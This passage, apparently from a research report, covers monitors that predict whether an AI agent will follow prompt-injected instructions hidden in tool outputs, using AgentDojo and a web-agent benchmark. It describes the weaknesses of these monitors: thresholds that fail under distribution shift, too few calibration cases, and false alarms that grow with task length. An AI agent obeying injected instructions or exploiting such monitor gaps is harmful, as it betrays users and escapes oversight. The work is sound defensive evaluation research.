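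Gao tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tools return text containing hidden malicious instructions. The probes used a language model's activations just after it received this text to predict whether the model would carry out the instructions. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. One probe ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92, but it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt when its threshold was set to flag at most 5% of cases by mistake.

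With a 10% target, another probe wrongly flagged 18.7% of cases, and combining it with a text-based monitor raised the rate to 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a rate of 18.7% or more would have had about a 0.2% chance of occurring. The thresholds therefore probably failed because the test tasks differed from the calibration tasks. False alarms were also concentrated in cases involving the messaging service Slack. At the 5% setting, the text-based monitor wrongly flagged 14.3% of these cases, compared with 2.7% of all cases.

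A second benchmark, in which an agent used a web application, had only 23 independent safe cases for calibration. Even a 10% target with 95% confidence requires 29. The probe's AUROC was 0.874, but Gao set no threshold and reported that the monitor had abstained. Reporting zero false alarms would have been true but misleading, since the monitor could not raise any alarm without a threshold.

For a nearest-neighbour monitor with a safe store, the corresponding score is the largest distance from the store at any step. Long tasks need separate attention because they have more steps at which a large distance can occur. If the steps are independent, a threshold that raises false alarms on 1% of safe ten-step tasks will raise them on about 5% of safe fifty-step tasks. The designer can calibrate the threshold separately for each range of task lengths, but each range then needs its own sample of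 safe tasks.
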